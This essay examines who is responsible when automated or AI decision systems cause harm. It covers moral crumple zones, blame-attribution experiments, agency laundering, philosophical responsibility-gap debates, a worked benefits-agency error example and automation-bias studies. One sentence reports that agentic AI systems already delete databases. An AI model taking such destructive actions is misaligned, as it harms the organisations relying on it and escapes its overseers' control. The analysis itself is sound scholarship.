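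The managers had some reason to blame the operator for the ruined milk. In the story, the shift supervisor had filled that container only half an hour earlier, and a full container usually lasts about four hours. A quick call to him might have saved the milk, but the calculation allows only two options, flushing or a 15-minute inspection. A score of 0 is right for the ordinary alert but understates the operator's responsibility in this one. Five people are also far too few to establish a general pattern, and Douer and colleagues call the answers anecdotal.

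### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when a system fails, even though she had little control over it. Elish compares her to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, because the nearest human absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation.

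One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, and without reliable readings the autopilot disconnected. Two co-pilots had to fly by hand while the captain was resting, and one of them pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. The stall warning added to the confusion because it stopped when the measured speed became so low that the computer rejected it as invalid, and started again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose.

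Crews of highly automated airliners rarely fly by hand at cruising altitude, so the co-pilots had little practice in the skill they suddenly needed. Public accounts of the crash still focused on their mistakes. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which compares AI failures with older disasters, quotes Elish's explanation that the autopilot had not malfunctioned in any way its certification recognised, so the pilot was the only part of the system that could have malfunctioned. The paper finds the same pattern in accounts of Chernobyl, where the plant's operators took much of the blame.

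The co-pilots did make a serious mistake, and other crews who lost their airspeed readings had landed safely. Elish can accept this, because her claim is that an account covering only the pilots leaves out the people who designed the warnings, certified the autopilot and decided how much practice crews should get. This is a persuasive criticism of an investigation or a newspaper report, but it does not show how much blame each of these people deserves. The ResQu model cannot show this either, because it works with averages.

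### How observers divide the blame

Experiments suggest that people blame supervising humans even when they can see that those humans had little chance to help. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, participants rated how responsible a driver, her partly automated car and its manufacturer were for a crash. They mainly blamed the driver, although they recognised that the automation had made it harder for her to avoid the crash.

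*The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* compared supervised AI systems and robots with fully autonomous ones. Participants considered the supervisor more responsible, and more deserving of punishment, when the machine was supervised. Everyone else connected with the machine received more blame when it was autonomous. Adding a supervisor thus seems to shift blame away from the organisations behind a system, which gives a company a reason to appoint one even if that person can change very little.

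The vignette study by Liu and Li shows that observers take a supervisor's control into account. Liu and Li gave 300 adults, none of them legal experts, one of three versions of a story about a legal decision. In each version, the decision turned out badly because the process had given too little weight to mitigating information. Participants rated a fictional human reviewer and the AI system on scales from 1 to 7.

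| What the AI did | What the reviewer did | Reviewer's responsibility | AI's responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found and organised documents | Assessed the evidence and made the recommendation | 5.56 | 1.99 |
| Made a recommendation with reasons | Could inspect the evidence and revise or reject it | 4.44 | 3.22 |
| Did most of the analysis | Mainly checked for obvious procedural errors, then confirmed | 3.87 | 4.76 |

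Even the reviewer who did little more than confirm the result received a rating close to the middle of the scale. Participants did not judge the court or the AI's developer, so the study cannot show whether they would have shifted blame from the reviewer to an organisation that could pay compensation or change the system. In the last version, the largest share of blame went to the AI system, which cannot pay compensation or change the system.

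Liu and Li changed the AI's work, the reviewer's authority and her opportunities to intervene all at once, so they cannot tell which of these mattered. The responsibility rating also combined legal responsibility, blame and the duty to prevent errors. If asked about each separately, participants might have said that the reviewer had a duty to catch the mistake but did not deserve punishment for missing it.

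Researchers disagree about whether people blame humans more than machines. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) used a story in which a human and an AI were involved in a crime. One told the other to make money by hacking bank accounts, and the other did it. Participants blamed the human more than the AI, whichever gave the order. But Meier, Wylie and Laham, in *Who's to Blame?*, found no such difference in three studies with 628 people. Their participants read about cases in driving, medicine and the military, and blamed whoever had broken a norm, whether human or machine. In the bank story both had done wrong, so participants needed some other reason to blame one more than the other.

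If observers blame people for breaking norms, the organisation that writes the rules has some influence over who gets blamed. A benefits agency could require caseworkers to verify every recommendation but give them only two minutes per file, which is too little time to do so. Any caseworker who missed an error would then have broken a rule, and observers might well blame her for it. Meier and colleagues also found that more blame for one party meant less for the other, so such a rule could benefit the agency by shifting blame to the caseworker.

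### Workers who explain decisions they did not make

Staff can also end up defending a system before anyone has identified a failure. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers about the software they used in their jobs. The six doctors still made the final decisions, but the five bank employees had to explain loan approvals and refusals that an automated system had decided. One banker said of customers who were refused, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me."

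The bank employees often could not give customers a good explanation. A loan officer recalled two friends in very similar situations, only one of whom got a loan. He could only say that he was sorry and did not know why. Two branch managers described customers who had gone bankrupt because of medical costs or a natural disaster, and who the managers thought deserved different treatment. The system gave the managers little opportunity to record such circumstances or change the result. Lee and colleagues call these employees explainers-of-record, because customers can get the bank to answer for its decision only through them.

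An employee who cannot change a decision at all has a ResQu score of 0 for it. She is like the caseworker whose name appears on letters that a machine has written, except that she also has to face the claimant. Lee and colleagues use the term accountability-authority asymmetry for the general problem of workers remaining accountable for outcomes that the system decides. They report that bank employees had to explain decisions, but not that employers punished them for bad ones. Under the stricter definition of accountability, which includes consequences, the employees may have been only partly accountable. Customers could ask an employee about a decision, but the employee could not tell them what had gone wrong.

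The five workers in management and service jobs faced a different pressure. A recruiting director said that his team usually went along with the AI's recommendation, and that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending." He was allowed to disagree, but if staff have to explain disagreeing and not agreeing, they will probably agree more often. They would then contribute less to decisions even though their formal powers hadn't changed, and someone who later examined the files would still see a human decision in every case.

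Sixteen interviews cannot show how common these situations are, especially since the researchers recruited through flyers and university mailing lists. The interviews do show that office workers may have to answer to customers for decisions they cannot change, so such situations are not limited to aircraft and control rooms.

### Agency laundering

An organisation can also hide its part in a decision by pointing to the machine. The philosophers Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham call this agency laundering. In their account, someone who is morally responsible for an outcome uses a technology to take some action, then lets its involvement keep others from demanding an explanation when things go badly. Their examples include Facebook's automated suggestions for advertisers, Uber's software for drivers and the algorithms some American schools used to evaluate teachers.

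Agency laundering differs from Cummings's moral buffer, which concerns how distant people feel from what they do. A manager may feel entirely responsible and still launder her agency by telling the public that the algorithm decided. Agency laundering also differs from a responsibility gap, because the person doing it can fairly be blamed but obscures that fact.

Something similar may have happened at Stanford's medical centre in 2020. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, recounts that only 7 of more than 1,300 resident physicians were on the list for the first doses of a Covid-19 vaccine, although residents were working on the front lines of the pandemic and the list included some administrators and remote workers. The leadership apologised and blamed the mistake on "very complex algorithms". But somebody had decided to use the algorithm and to act on its list, and the apology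 drew attention away from those decisions. It is hard to tell from outside whether this was a deliberate attempt to avoid blame or a poor explanation.

Joo tested whether such excuses work better when an AI system seems to have a mind. In the first of three studies, 180 people read about AI systems that had done something wrong, such as labelling photos of Black people as gorillas, and divided up the responsibility. On average, they assigned about 40% to the programmer, 35% to the company, 17% to the government and 8% to the AI system. Participants who saw more of a mind in the AI gave it more of the responsibility and the company less.

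In the next two studies, Joo varied how human the AI seemed. One group read about an ordinary algorithm, while another read about "Tay", who was tall, liked hiking and had a dog. Among 163 participants, these details raised blame for the AI from 2.4 to 3.0 on a seven-point scale. They did not lower blame for anyone else, and the company's rating rose slightly, though not significantly. In the last study, 101 participants again divided 100% of the blame, this time for an AI system that had shown violent videos to a small child. When the AI had a name and a hobby, its share rose from 6% to 10%, and the company's fell from 29% to 23%.

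The evidence that a humanlike AI protects the company is therefore weak. The effect appeared only when the shares of blame had to add up to 100%, so any extra blame for the AI had to be taken from someone else. The results of the last study were also only just significant, and Joo used one-sided tests. Neither change would have been significant in the more usual two-sided tests, which are stricter. Even in the versions that made the AI most humanlike, it received much less blame than the company.

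The last study added a management team that made the final decisions about the videos together with the algorithm. This team received the largest share of the blame, about 30%, whether or not the AI had a personality. An organisation trying to avoid blame would probably benefit more from having such a team than from giving its software a name.

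## Whether autonomy leaves no one responsible

Joo asked people to divide 100% of the blame for an AI system's mistake, so they could not answer that nobody was to blame, which some philosophers think is sometimes the right answer. Surveys cannot settle whether anyone is responsible, because an operator may feel innocent of a harm she could have prevented, and observers may blame a supervisor who had no chance to intervene.

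An invented case makes the philosophers' claim easier to test. A benefits agency buys a learning system to decide claims. The developer tests it on thousands of old claims, and the agency runs it alongside its caseworkers for a year and finds that it makes fewer mistakes than they do. After launch, the system keeps learning from new fraud cases and starts to treat many small bank deposits as a sign of hidden income. At first the sign is reliable. Then a delivery company begins to pay its riders after every trip, and the system refuses 60 riders who qualify for aid. Some of them fall behind on their rent. An operator monitors the total number of refusals, but 60 more make no visible difference. Nobody had good reason to expect this failure.

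### Control and knowledge

On most accounts, a person deserves blame for a harm only if she had some control over it and knew, or should have known, that it could happen. The handbook chapter *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) gives the example of a driver who runs a red light and causes an accident. Not knowing the rule does not excuse her, because drivers have a duty to know it. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, add that the person must be a moral agent, able to recognise moral reasons and act on them. Young children do not meet this condition, and most philosophers think today's machines do not either.

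Those who believe in responsibility gaps argue that a learning system gives each person involved an excuse. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, trace the argument about developers to the philosopher Robert Sparrow's 2007 work on autonomous weapons. Sparrow holds that a system that learns from its surroundings may make decisions that reflect its experience as much as its original programming, and that at some point its programmers can neither control nor predict what it does. In the riders' case, the developer never wrote a rule about small deposits.

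Sparrow and another philosopher, Heather Roff, excuse the deployer for a similar reason. A military commander who sends out an autonomous weapon broadly influences what it does but does not select its targets. The agency's managers chose the system and set its goals, but none of them decided to refuse a rider. The operator had even less control, since the refusals took effect without her involvement and she could not tell from the totals on her screen that anything was wrong.

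This argument treats control and knowledge as all-or-nothing. The developer could not predict that the system would refuse the riders, but the tests showed roughly how many eligible people it would refuse. Similarly, an insurer knows roughly how many houses will burn down in a year without knowing which ones. Roff accepts that programmers have a duty of care and may be partly responsible if they neglect it. But she thinks they could be responsible for the wrongful act itself only if they had some knowledge that it would occur. Much of the dispute is about whether knowing the risk is enough to make them responsible for the act.

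### Two definitions of a responsibility gap

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich proposed a definition in 2019 that both Veluwenkamp and Hindriks and Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, quote and criticise. In Himmelreich's view, there is a responsibility gap if and only if

1. a "merely minimal agent" does something,
2. no one is responsible for it, and
3. a human who had done the same thing would have been responsible.

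A minimal agent can reason and act on its own but cannot respond to moral considerations. When nobody is responsible for what such an agent does, people feel that something is missing because the agent has taken over a person's job. They don't feel this when a tree falls on a house, although nobody is responsible then either, because they don't think of the tree as having replaced a person.

Königs objects that it is unclear whether the third condition is met, because that depends on which human we imagine. A caseworker who refused a rider without asking where the small deposits came from would probably be to blame. If her managers had taught her that such deposits always meant fraud, she might have a good excuse. Himmelreich's definition does not specify which caseworker to compare with the system. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks doubt that an adult is the right comparison. They suggest comparing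 a minimal agent with a young child, who also lacks moral agency and whom nobody would blame.

Königs defines a responsibility gap by asking why nobody is responsible, rather than by using the imaginary human. On his definition, a gap exists when an autonomous system does something for which it would be unfair to blame anyone, and the system's autonomy is the reason it would be unfair. There is no gap if, for example, nobody is to blame because the operator was acting under someone else's control. Königs also considers a third condition, that people want to hold someone to account, but treats it as optional. There could therefore be a gap even if the riders just reapplied and didn't want to hold anyone to account.

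Königs assumes that responsibility disappears completely. *Responsibility gaps*, an overview of the debate, allows for partial gaps by defining a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility can be assigned under the leading theories and how much strongly seems warranted intuitively. On this definition, there could be a gap even if the managers deserved a little blame, as long as much more blame seemed warranted. But that intuition may be excessive, so someone who defines gaps this way still has to show that it is reasonable.

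### Tracing the harm to an earlier choice

A drunk driver who hits a pedestrian may have been unable to steer properly. He is still to blame, because while he was sober he could have decided not to drive. Philosophers call this argument tracing, since it follows a harm back to a time when someone had enough control and knowledge. The handbook chapter applies it to a driver with epilepsy who knows that he could have a seizure at the wheel. If he drives anyway, has a seizure and injures a cyclist, he is responsible for the injury even though he had lost control of the car.

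The chapter applies the same reasoning to autonomous weapons and cars. A commander cannot know when or where a weapon will kill civilians, but he knows, or should know, that it could. If he weighs the advantages and dangers and then deploys it, he accepts responsibility for the risk. Himmelreich similarly argues that a commander who cannot control a particular harm still controls the risk of it.

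Tracing can also lead to someone other than the machine's user. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks point out that if you sabotage someone else's car, you may well be to blame for the resulting accident. They use the term "enablers" for the designers, manufacturers, regulators and others who make it possible for an autonomous system to act. If a self-driving car hits someone because its engineers were negligent, the engineers are indirectly to blame.

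"Nobody could have predicted what the system would do" is a weaker excuse than it seems. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) imagine a manager at a car company who knows that nobody can sufficiently predict how a vehicle will behave, and puts it on the road anyway. They think it is legitimate to blame her for that decision. They are less sure about blaming the technology's developers, because they have less power over such decisions.

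The riders are a harder case. By the chapter's reasoning, the agency's managers seem to be responsible, because they knew that their system would wrongly refuse some people. But knowing that a kind of harm can happen is not enough for blame. Every careful driver knows that cars sometimes kill people, yet Veluwenkamp and Hindriks consider blameless a sober driver who has an accident, without negligence or recklessness, because the sun is in her eyes. The driver with epilepsy differs from her because he takes a much greater risk. The agency's tests suggested that the system would wrong fewer people than its caseworkers did, which makes the managers more like the sober driver.

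The handbook chapter defines a responsible person as a suitable candidate for praise or punishment, whether or not they receive either. By this definition, the managers could be responsible even if they should not be punished. The chapter also accepts that there may be a responsibility gap when nobody could have foreseen the consequences.

### Careful use and blameless accidents

Königs gives the example of an engineer who builds an autonomous vehicle and sends it out without trying to anticipate or reduce the risks. The vehicle injures bystanders. She could not control or predict its movements, but she is plainly to blame because she did not take reasonable care. She would be even more clearly to blame if she had known that the risk was high or had wanted to hurt someone. Königs concludes that responsibility gaps can plausibly arise only when the harm does not result from carelessness or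 malice.

If those who believe in responsibility gaps say that a machine's autonomy excuses even careless and malicious people, hardly anyone will agree. If they say that it excuses only careful people, they have to explain what it excuses those people from, since careful people often escape blame for accidents with ordinary machines too. Königs asks for an example of conduct that is blameless when it leads an autonomous system to do harm but would be blameworthy if it led a conventional machine to do the same. Without one, he sees little reason to believe in gaps, although he does not rule them out.

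The riders' case might be an example. A programmer who wrote the rule about small deposits by hand would have had an opportunity to ask who else might receive them, and it could have been careless not to ask. Nobody wrote the rule in the learning system, so nobody had that opportunity. But a careful programmer might have asked and found no one, because the delivery company had not yet changed how it paid its riders. She would then be as blameless as the developer of the learning system, and the machine's autonomy would not affect who deserved blame. So the case is an example only if writing the rule would have led a careful person to notice the danger.

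In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) deny that there are responsibility gaps. They hold that either a harm is blameless or someone, such as a designer, manufacturer or regulator, is indirectly to blame for it. In a later article, they also argue that the idea of a gap is self-contradictory. They define a gap as a situation in which blame is fitting but no human can be blamed. They reason that if blame is fitting, there is a reason to assign it, and that nobody can have a reason to do something impossible. They conclude that it must be possible to assign the blame, so there can be no gap.

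The argument succeeds only against definitions that require blame to be fitting. Königs's two conditions, that nobody deserves blame and that the system's autonomy explains why, involve no contradiction. If autonomy does explain why the managers are blameless, Königs would call the riders' case a gap, while Hindriks and Veluwenkamp would call it an accident. They could still agree that the managers do not deserve blame, and would then disagree mainly about what to call the situation.

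Hindriks and Veluwenkamp think the real danger is a control gap, in which a machine's actual control over its behaviour falls short of the moral control it should imitate, exposing people to an unacceptable risk. The enablers have a duty to prevent this. The acceptable risk may be lower for machines than for people, because we may forgive human limitations that a machine need not have. The managers therefore cannot defend themselves just by showing that the system made fewer mistakes than the caseworkers. They may also have had a duty to check whether the signs of fraud it relied on were still reliable.

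Someone has to decide how much care is enough. The philosophers Simpson and Müller compare AI systems with bridges. A bridge sometimes collapses without anyone being to blame, and they think we can accept this if the builders took all reasonable precautions and made the risk as low as the technology allowed. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that we do not yet know what counts as reasonable care for AI, and they worry that engineers would end up setting the standard for themselves. Courts that deal with medical negligence have moved away from relying only on the opinion of other doctors, partly because the profession may protect its own interests.

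In the riders' case, engineers might think a year of testing was more than enough, while an adviser who helps people with their claims might answer that the agency should have compared refusals across occupations every month. If she is right, the managers were careless and there is no responsibility gap. Anyone who calls a harm unforeseeable has to show that a reasonable check would have missed it.

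The managers' excuse is also temporary. Once a few riders have won their appeals, the agency can find out what went wrong. If it then lets the system refuse more riders for the same reason, it can no longer say it had no reason to expect the harm. So even if careful use does create gaps in responsibility, an agency that investigates its mistakes can keep them short. An agency that ignores complaints may stay ignorant for longer, but it would be to blame for its ignorance.

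### Tigard and the practice of holding people responsible

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020), the philosopher Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. Oimann and Tollon connect his reasoning to a 1962 paper by the philosopher Peter Strawson. Before Strawson, philosophers usually thought that we must find out whether someone is responsible before we can hold her responsible. Strawson reversed the order. He thought that people are responsible because of our practices of holding one another responsible, which include reactions such as resentment.

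Oimann and Tollon find it plausible that Tigard shares this view. He describes responsibility as a flexible practice that includes demanding explanations as well as blaming. The riders, for example, could demand reasons, and the agency could explain, apologise, pay them what they were owed and change the system. The riders would then be holding the agency responsible without first proving that a particular manager had enough control over the refusals.

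But if practice alone decided who was responsible, the people in Elish's moral crumple zones would deserve blame simply because others blamed them. In Oimann and Tollon's example, a society starts to hold young children morally responsible, but this does not make the children responsible. Philosophers who follow Strawson usually reply that a reaction must also be fitting. But it is hard to explain why blaming a child is unfitting without mentioning what the child can understand and control. Control and knowledge therefore still matter to blame under Tigard's approach. The approach works better for explanations and repairs, which the riders can fairly demand even if nobody deserves blame.

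Oimann and Tollon found no author who follows Strawson in this way and also believes in responsibility gaps. They suggest that the two sides often talk past each other because they disagree about what responsibility is. Those who start from control look for a person with the right abilities, while those who start from practice ask how people should respond to the new technology.

### Four gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that people who talk about "the" responsibility gap are mixing up at least four problems.

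| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for a wrong | A self-driving car has an avoidable crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their reasons and actions to one another | A doctor cannot tell a patient why an AI system led her to a diagnosis |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain and justify decisions to the public | A government relies on a private company's system that outsiders cannot examine |
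| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to carry it out | A manager thinks only about the technical benefits of a product |

Matthias, Königs, and Hindriks and Veluwenkamp are mostly concerned with culpability. Moral accountability, as Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use the term, is less threatening, because people often ask each other for reasons without wanting to blame anyone. A doctor can be morally accountable without facing any consequences. Public accountability, a term the two take from the political scientist Mark Bovens, is stricter, because officials answer to a forum, such as a parliament, and may face consequences.

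Governments can create public accountability gaps by changing who makes the important choices. In a traditional welfare office, caseworkers met claimants and had considerable discretion. When an office automates, much of this discretion passes to the programmers who turn the law into software and the analysts who choose the data. The public rarely sees what they do, and many work for private companies. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, which describes contractors who could not or would not explain errors in the systems that some American states used to allocate welfare benefits.

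Active responsibility concerns what people do before anything goes wrong. It can fail because people do not recognise their duty, as when a manager believes that protecting users' privacy is not her job. It can also fail because people cannot fulfil a duty they accept. Soldiers may know that they must use a new weapon lawfully but lack the training to do so, or the strength to resist pressure from their superiors.

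These distinctions show why people can be right that nobody is accountable, even if philosophers are right to doubt that anyone escapes deserved blame. Australia's aged-care tool follows fixed rules, so nobody can blame its mistakes on unpredictable learning. But the department did not explain the tool adequately, which in Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's terms is mainly a problem of public accountability. They stress that systems that do not learn can also have responsibility gaps.

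An organisation can also close one gap and leave others open. Suppose the agency installs software that shows exactly why the system refused each rider. The staff could then give riders reasons, which would help with moral accountability. But being able to explain a refusal afterwards does not mean anyone could have predicted it, so there might still be nobody to blame. Nor would the software give anyone the duty, or the time, to look for similar errors. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use the term "technical solutionism" for the expectation that explainable AI will close all four gaps.

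Santoni de Sio and Mecacci have a similar concern about legal reforms. They object to treating compensation as a substitute for the other kinds of responsibility, though they do not oppose compensation itself. A no-fault scheme would help the riders, since it could pay their rent arrears without proof that anyone was careless. But the riders might still not learn why the system refused them, parliament might still be unable to question the supplier, and the engineers might still think that preventing such errors was someone else's job. A company that can easily afford the payments might even see them as a normal cost of doing business.

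### Failing to find the responsible person

Sometimes a person deserves blame but nobody can identify her. The handbook chapter compares this to stepping in chewing gum on the street. Whoever dropped it was wrong to do so but is long gone. The chapter does not count such cases as responsibility gaps, because a responsible person exists.

Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, recommends changing the concept so that it does cover them. He considers the current concept defective and proposes replacing it with two more precise ones. An "epistemic responsibility gap" exists when it is difficult to identify who is to blame, and a "control misalignment" exists when control is not distributed as it should be. The benefits agency could have either problem without the other. If the developer, the supplier of bank data and the agency had all changed the system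 in the same week, investigators might not be able to tell whose change had harmed the riders. Better records could solve this. If the records showed that only the developer could correct the deposit rule, while the agency had to deal with the riders, the agency would know whom to call but would still lack the control it needed.

The revision has a practical advantage, since an organisation can keep better records or give someone the power to intervene without first settling whether there are cases where no one is to blame. But it partly changes the subject, because Matthias claimed that such cases exist, and finding the right person faster does not answer that claim if there is no such person.

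When many people contribute to a harm, it is especially hard to identify who is to blame. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. The handbook chapter's example is the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the ship was unstable to begin with. Several people were responsible, but it was hard to say how responsible each one was. Königs distinguishes this problem from responsibility gaps because it can occur without an autonomous machine.

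The two problems can occur together when organisations use agentic AI systems, which carry out multi-step tasks and can use other software. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, write that such systems already delete databases, advise patients and generate legal documents, and that the law is not prepared for them. A benefits agency might use one agent to read a claimant's documents, a second to calculate her income, a third to decide the claim and a fourth to write the letter. If the first agent misreads a date, the second may count a pension twice, the third may refuse the claim, and the fourth may confidently explain the refusal.

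Small error rates can add up in such a chain. Suppose each of the four agents is right 99% of the time, their errors are independent, and any error spoils the result. The whole chain is then right only 0.99⁴, or about 96%, of the time, so about four claimants in a hundred get a wrong result even if no supplier was careless. Responsibility can still be traced to the deployer, because someone at the agency decided to connect the four agents and could have tested them together before using them on real claims. Tracing is harder if the agents choose for themselves which other agents to use, because the agency may never have tested the combination that failed.

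### Whose values a decision reflects

Even when the records show who approved a decision, they may not show whose judgement it expressed. Zeiser (2024), in *Owning Decisions*, raises this problem for tools that advise a human decision-maker. He asks whether the decision really belongs to the human, which he takes to depend on whether it reflects her values. Most discussions of such tools are instead about who is to blame for an error.

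Zeiser's example is Susan, a recruiter who has to choose one candidate from many applications. If she read them all herself, she would balance diversity, team spirit and specialist skills in her own way. She would value a good work ethic but be wary of workaholics. Instead she uses an AI system to rank the candidates, without fully understanding how it weighs experience against education or takes diversity into account. If she follows its advice, the decision may rest on values she has never endorsed. He calls this an attributability gap. It can arise even if the system makes no mistake and Susan chooses an excellent candidate.

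In a benefits office, such values can be hidden in the cutoff for refusing a claim. Suppose a program estimates the probability that a claimant is ineligible. If wrongly refusing an eligible person is as bad as wrongly paying an ineligible one, the office should refuse a claim when the probability is above 50%. If a wrongful refusal is four times as bad, it should refuse only above 80%. A claimant at 65% is refused under the first standard and paid under the second. A caseworker who sees only "refuse" cannot tell which standard the program used, so she might sign the refusal even though she would have paid the claimant if she had known.

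Zeiser suggests several ways to keep such decisions in human hands. The tool could show the user the values built into it so that she can decide whether she endorses them, or it could let her adjust them. It is not enough for her values to match the tool's without her knowing it. A tool could also provide information without recommending anything, but Zeiser argues that even this can influence whose values shape the decision. In the benefits office, for example, a program could label a claim "high risk" without recommending a decision, but somebody would still have had to decide how much risk counted as high.

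Owning a decision is also different from having a high ResQu score. The caseworker who studies every file but nearly always agrees with the program has a low score, even though her decisions express her own judgement. The coin-tosser has the highest score without using any judgement.

A caseworker's own values should matter only up to a point. A recruiter may have wide discretion, but claimants have a right to the benefits the law provides, whether their caseworker is lenient or strict. For a benefits office, it may matter more that legislators or senior officials have chosen the standard and can defend it. This is possible even with a fully autonomous system, provided somebody makes the choice. If the managers buy a program with a 50% threshold and never ask about it, the office will treat a wrongful refusal as no worse than a wrongful payment, although nobody there has decided that this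 is right.

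## How lost accountability can reduce or cancel the benefit

A benefits office that uses a program to decide claims may refuse fewer eligible people than its caseworkers did, even if the office never asked about the program's cutoff. Critics can accept this and still argue that claimants lose out. Developers and operators who do not expect to answer for errors may take less care to prevent them, and errors may go uncorrected because nobody has to look for them. Victims may find that no one owes them compensation or an explanation. Users or the public may also refuse to accept the system, and then nobody benefits from its accuracy.

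### A worked example

Imagine an agency that decides 10,000 claims a year. Its caseworkers get 5% of them wrong, and an AI system would get 3% wrong. But claimants can appeal a caseworker's decision to a supervisor, and supervisors eventually correct 40% of the caseworkers' errors. Whether the AI system does better overall depends on how many of its errors somebody corrects.

| Who decides | Errors | Later repaired | Left unrepaired |
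|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | 500 | 200 (40%) | 300 |
| AI system, no repairs | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| AI system, some repairs | 300 | 60 (20%) | 240 |
| Less careful AI system, few repairs | 350 | 35 (10%) | 315 |

If nobody repairs the system's errors, both options leave 300 people with a wrong decision, which cancels the benefit of the system's greater accuracy. If the agency repairs just 20% of them, the system leaves 240, still fewer than the caseworkers. In the last row, the developer tested less thoroughly, so the system gets 3.5% of claims wrong, and the agency repairs only 10% of the errors. Together, these two changes make the system leave more people with a wrong decision than the caseworkers do, though neither change would have done so alone.

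The number of unrepaired errors is N × e × (1 − r), where N is the number of decisions, e the error rate and r the share of errors repaired. The caseworkers get 5% of decisions wrong and 40% of those errors are repaired, which leaves 0.05 × 0.6, or 3%, of all decisions wrong. A system that got 4% wrong would need a repair rate above 25% to leave fewer errors unrepaired, while one that got 2% wrong would do so with no repairs. The more accurate a system is, the more accountability an agency can lose before claimants end up worse off.

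This count treats a repaired error as harmless, but a claimant who wins her appeal after six months may already have lost her home. If a repaired error does a quarter as much harm as an unrepaired one, the caseworkers' 500 errors do as much harm as 350 unrepaired ones, which is more than the system's 300 errors do even if nobody repairs them. The count also leaves out speed and cost. If both options leave 300 people with a wrong decision but the system decides in a day instead of a month, the agency still has a reason to use it.

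Refusal can reduce the gain to zero but no further, because each refused decision goes back to the process that the system was supposed to replace. Suppose claimants can ask for a caseworker instead of the system that leaves 240 unrepaired errors. If half of them do, and their claims are no harder than the others, the caseworkers leave 150 unrepaired errors and the system leaves 120. The total is 270, so the gain falls from 60 to 30. If everyone asks for a caseworker, the total is 300 and the gain is zero. Unrepaired harm can push the total above 300, as it does with the system that leaves 315 unrepaired errors.

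The limit holds only while the agency keeps its caseworkers, and it does not count what the agency spent on the system. If the agency has dismissed its caseworkers, a claimant who will not deal with the system may get no decision, which could leave her worse off than before the agency automated.

### Whether accountable operators check more

The best-known evidence that accountability makes operators careful is a 2000 flight simulation study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick. Participants who had to justify themselves made fewer errors of commission (following a wrong instruction from the automated aid) and fewer errors of omission (missing a problem the aid did not flag). *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) describes the study as showing that it helped to make people responsible for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

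Some small later experiments point the same way. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, Shah and Bliss (2017) had 52 students identify targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those the researchers held accountable. In *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Wilkins (2019) had 40 people play a simulation game with an automated partner and no researcher in charge. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half were told that nobody was collecting data. The groups' scores differed, but the second group may have thought the game did not count. Wilkins calls the results inconclusive.

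Professionals may be harder to influence. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation bias*, had airline pilots fly simulated flights and made some of them accountable, which had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this pattern only when they looked back through the data. Conscientious pilots might feel accountable and check their instruments regardless of what the researchers told them.

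Kupfer and colleagues found a similar gap between feeling responsible and acting on it. Their 93 participants, mostly students, played recruiters who had to choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. A dashboard showed ratings of the applicants, including three deliberate errors per job that participants could discover only by opening the applicants' details. One group read that European law obliged them to verify the ratings, that they were responsible for the selection, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasons. They reported feeling more responsible than the control group (3.5 versus 2.6 on a five-point scale) but did not check the applicants' details more intensively. Another group, which read that similar systems can make errors and that it was essential to check all the relevant information before deciding, did check more.

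Checking was associated with better choices in both tasks, but reminding participants of their responsibility did not lead them to check. Perhaps they did not take the coming questions seriously because nothing bad would happen if they answered poorly. It is also possible that people who feel responsible look for mistakes only if they know the machine can be wrong.

*When humans stop thinking* (Le and Kunz, 2026) is the largest and most recent of these studies, with six experiments and 1,370 participants in total. In the first experiment, participants played marketing employees who reviewed four AI-generated posts for a clothing shop. Two posts contained false information, such as a claim that the shop was open around the clock. Some participants had to check the posts thoroughly and justify their decisions to a manager. The others only had to do a basic check, and the posts could go straight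 to the client.

Participants who felt less accountable were more complacent about checking, and the more complacent ones were more likely to approve the false posts. Le and Kunz found the same pattern among 160 retail workers who reviewed an AI-generated summary of customer feedback. In a later experiment about refunds, low accountability was clearly linked to complacency only when the task was complicated and participants also had many other urgent tasks, as would be the case in an overworked benefits office.

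These results support the argument less firmly than the number of participants suggests. Le and Kunz's main analysis uses how accountable participants said they felt, not simply the instructions they received, so some other trait could explain both the feeling and the complacency. Low accountability had no significant direct effect on whether participants approved the false posts, and its link to approval through complacency was small. For one of the false posts, the estimated direct effect was in the opposite direction.

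The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the size and persistence of automation bias "appear to vary by task, interface, and accountability". An agency that wants careful operators probably needs to do more than tell them they are responsible. Someone has to ask them for their reasons, and they need enough time and information to form good ones.

### Developers and the incentive argument

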